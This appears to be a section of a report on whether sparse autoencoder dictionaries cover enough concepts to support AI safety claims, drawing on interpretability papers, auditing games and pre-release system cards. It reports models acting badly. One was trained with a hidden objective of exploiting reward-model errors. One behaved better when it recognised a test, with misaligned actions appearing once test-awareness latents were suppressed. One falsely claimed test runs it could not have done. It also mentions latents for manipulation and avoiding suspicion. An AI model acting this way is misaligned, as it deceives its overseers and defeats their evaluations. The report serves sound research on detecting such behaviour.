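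Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, criticized the Sonnet paper on the day it appeared. Sixteen days earlier, he had published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would achieve, and he judged that the Sonnet paper fulfilled three of them. For instance, it gave proofs of concept for useful tasks but did not show that the method could find and remove a harmful behavior as well as existing methods.

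Casper praised the experiments but objected that the team had chosen its examples to illustrate success. Casper wanted researchers to choose the tasks beforehand and compare the results with those of other tools. Casper also suspected that Anthropic was overselling the work as safety research, and blamed such publicity for a policy memo's claim that the "black box" problem was solved.

The complaint about examples bears directly on coverage. Researchers who choose a concept after looking through the dictionary never come across a missing one.

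One reader replied that it was unfair to blame Anthropic for the memo, since the company had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. Casper largely agreed, but still argued that bold headline claims contribute to such misunderstandings.

Another reader asked whether steering the model counted as a practical task. Casper answered that the team had neither decided on the changes in advance nor compared steering with other ways to edit a model's behavior, but conceded that a good comparison would be difficult, partly because a dictionary takes so much compute to train.

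A third reader defended Anthropic's priorities, arguing that it was important to know whether the method works on large models. Outsiders could not run that scaling experiment, the reader said, but they could test usefulness themselves. The reader would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on evaluation within a year.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their work shows only that many features seem plausibly useful for safety, not that any are. They also did not treat the existence of a feature as evidence of danger, because a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

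### The case for an incomplete dictionary

The usual alternative to a dictionary is a linear probe for each concept. Templeton and colleagues argued that each probe could require new labeled examples, whereas one dictionary provides millions of latents, and finding a relevant one typically takes only a few prompts. The compute used to train the dictionary is spread over all the concepts that anyone might look up.

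How worthwhile a dictionary is depends on how many of its latents people use. A team that needs detectors for 50 known dangers may spend less by labeling 50 sets of examples. Each latent also takes more compute as coverage improves, because under the square rule the average compute per living latent grows in proportion to the number of living latents. At a billion living latents, each would take about 85 times as much compute as in a dictionary the size of Sonnet's largest.

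Templeton and colleagues also argued that a dictionary can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for, like the latent for internal conflict that was active when Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. Their other example was Othello-GPT. Researchers first assumed that the model would represent black and white pieces, but it represented the current player's pieces and the opponent's. Dictionary learning would not have relied on that assumption.

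The team compared some of its latents with simple probes, each built by subtracting the model's activity on a few negative examples from its activity on a few positive ones. The researchers could not interpret any of the probe directions from the text that activated them most. Steering along these directions mostly failed, even where steering with a latent worked. These results are evidence for dictionaries only when labeled examples are scarce, and the team left open whether the advantage would be compelling in practice.

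Peng, Movva and colleagues developed the argument from discovery further in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, first posted in 2025. They distinguish acting on known concepts, such as detecting sycophancy or steering a model away from it, from discovering unknown ones, such as finding which concepts make a headline popular.

According to Peng, Movva and colleagues, classifiers for known concepts do worse with latents than with the original activity, partly because a dictionary's reconstruction contains less information.

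Anthropic's research on how a model writes rhymes has been cited as an example of discovering unknown concepts. After a first line ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, which the researchers confirmed by intervening on the model's activity.

Unreliable latents can also be useful for discovery. If researchers use a latent to form the hypothesis that a certain kind of headline attracts readers, they can then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. A latent that misses half the relevant headlines may still lead them to a correct conclusion, but if they used it as a detector, each miss would be a failure.

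This reasoning covers latents that work badly, but not latents that are missing, because researchers can't test an idea that never occurred to them. An incomplete dictionary can still produce real discoveries, since a confirmed finding holds whatever else the dictionary is missing, but researchers can't tell from those findings how much remains undiscovered. Safety work includes tasks that start from a known concept, such as monitoring for help with biological weapons, and tasks that don't, such as looking for a hidden objective.

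### Google DeepMind's change of priority

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reasoned that if the method would ever help with ambitious goals, it should already be competitive on some practical task. They tested it on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

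The team trained its probes on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful ones included jailbreaks, which are text added to get past a model's refusals. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training prompts. It also included harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

The score was the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. A linear probe on the layer's full activity scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could fit it, but they did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected the latent probes to generalize better than the linear probe on full activity, because a few meaningful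 latents seemed less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Smith and colleagues listed missing latents as one of several possible causes. The dictionary might also have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely, harmful intent might not reduce to a few simple concepts, or accidental patterns might have latents just as good as those for the real signal. The researchers guessed that a mixture of these was responsible.

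Their most direct evidence on gaps came from training a linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction instead of the model's full activity. The probe's score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had therefore lost information about harmful intent. Missing latents could explain this, but so could latents with slightly wrong directions or strengths.

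Further training on conversations reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts to 0.039 and closed about half the gap between the probes that used latents and the linear probe. The original dictionaries' training data did not include the model's own replies, so they may have lacked latents specific to chat. A shortage of free latents does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since the results did not change significantly when the team reset some latents before the extra training so that they could learn something new.

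In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 classification tasks, including versions with few examples or incorrect labels. They reported in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that probes built on sparse autoencoder latents do not consistently beat ordinary methods under these conditions.

The dictionaries did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which led the team to realize that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data. The correction probably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison somewhat understates the dictionary's value. But Kantamneni and colleagues could also find accidental patterns of this kind with simpler methods.

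Smith and colleagues stressed that sparse autoencoders still had some use, and thought them especially promising for investigating puzzling behavior. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 that December. The probe comparison is good evidence against relying on latents to detect a known danger when labeled examples are available, but much weaker evidence about using them to search for an unknown one.

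### The auditing game

Anthropic tested such a search in an auditing game that it published in March 2025. One group of researchers trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

Three teams identified the objective. All three had access to the model's internals and training data, and between them their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, failed.

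The three teams succeeded despite missing latents, but the game was a fairly easy test of coverage. The designers had implanted the objective partly by training the model on documents that described the reward models' errors, so the relevant ideas appeared explicitly in the training data. If a model developed an objective by accident, its training data might not include any such documents.

Searching the training documents by meaning, without looking inside the model, also worked, so the success does not show that the dictionary was necessary either. Smith and colleagues still counted model auditing among the few promising signs for sparse autoencoders.

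### Latents in pre-release assessments

Anthropic has since used latents to examine models before releasing them. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one training snapshot, then compared how strongly its latents activated in an early snapshot and in the final model.

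In scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, some of the largest increases were in latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. The final model apparently represented these scenarios more strongly as artificial, which could make its good behavior in them weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

To test this, the researchers suppressed these latents and related directions in 100 scenarios. Without suppression, Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions. Suppressing certain directions raised the rate to as much as 8–9%, below the rate of about 11% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Suppressing ten random latents produced no misaligned actions.

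This useful discovery came from a dictionary that was probably incomplete, but the dictionary was not the only clue. In more than 80% of these scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 said that it was being tested. Some of the directions were also built without a dictionary, using pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one stating that a scenario is fictional and another stating that it is real.

Gaps in coverage matter more for what the audit did not find. No latents for deception or secrecy appeared among the notable changes. Anthropic called its experiments "far from airtight" and acknowledged that this absence did not rule out strategic deception. The comparison could also have missed a deception latent that was in the dictionary. A latent equally active in both snapshots would not have stood out, and one active on only a few tokens would have had little effect on the averages.

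Anthropic did not report the size of the dictionary, but some latents have identification numbers above one million, so it probably had at least a million latents. If it was not much larger, the threshold measured on Claude 3 Sonnet would be about one mention per million tokens, and the dictionary would lack latents for many concepts rarer than that.

The researchers also checked whether four of the latents could predict bad behavior in an earlier snapshot without any suppression. Among responses that did not mention being tested, the latents separated good from bad behavior only slightly better than chance. Most of the variation therefore had other causes, and the experiment can't show whether the dictionary had latents for those causes.

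Anthropic used latents again for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic applied the autoencoder to a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents included ones for strategic manipulation, bypassing security and avoiding suspicion. These examples show that a dictionary can learn concepts that matter for safety, but they don't show how many such concepts it lacks.

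Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) instead analyzes internal activity with natural language autoencoders, which produce a written description of the model's activity at a token. In one example, the model claimed that its new game strategy had won in test runs, although it had no way to run code. The descriptions for the tokens in that claim indicated that the model was inventing the result.

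This method has no fixed list of latents, so it can't miss a concept because the list lacks a latent for it. But it can still miss things for other reasons. Anthropic applied it to conversations that its behavioral monitoring had already flagged, so the method would also have missed any deception that the monitoring overlooked.

### Which claims need complete coverage

Claims that something is absent need the most coverage. For example, Templeton and colleagues wrote that they might one day be able to say that suppressing or activating certain features "provides high assurance" that Claude will not give helpful advice on weapons of mass destruction. To justify this, researchers would need to know that the model cannot produce the same advice another way, including through features the dictionary lacks. Both this claim and the claim that a model has no hidden objective would need nearly complete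 coverage, reliable latents and thorough tests.

Monitoring for known dangers requires much less coverage. Each danger needs one detector whose miss rate has been measured on realistic examples, and features missing elsewhere in the dictionary don't affect that detector. If a linear probe detects the danger better than a latent does, the monitor doesn't need a dictionary. But this kind of monitoring will miss any danger that nobody identified in advance.

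Researchers need only the latents involved and a test of their effect to show that something is present. The finding that suppressing certain latents changed Sonnet 4.5's behavior would still hold even if the dictionary lacked 99% of the model's features.

Researchers can also explain a single output when some features are missing, provided they measure how much of the output the known latents account for. The error terms in Anthropic's circuit tracing show how much of the explanation is missing, without an estimate of the total number of features.

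Smith and colleagues argued that even detecting deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, may not require finding all of the true features. A good approximation of them might be enough to catch a deceptive model. Clearing an honest model is harder because it requires showing that deception is absent.

Anthropic's auditing game had only one hidden objective. Auditors could estimate what a partial dictionary misses by repeating the game with many different ones. If they found all *n* objectives in a random sample, they could conclude with 95% confidence that their audit misses at most about 3/*n* of such objectives, or 10% for 30 objectives and 1% for 300. This test would measure all four steps of an audit together without requiring a count of features, but the result would apply only to objectives like the planted ones.
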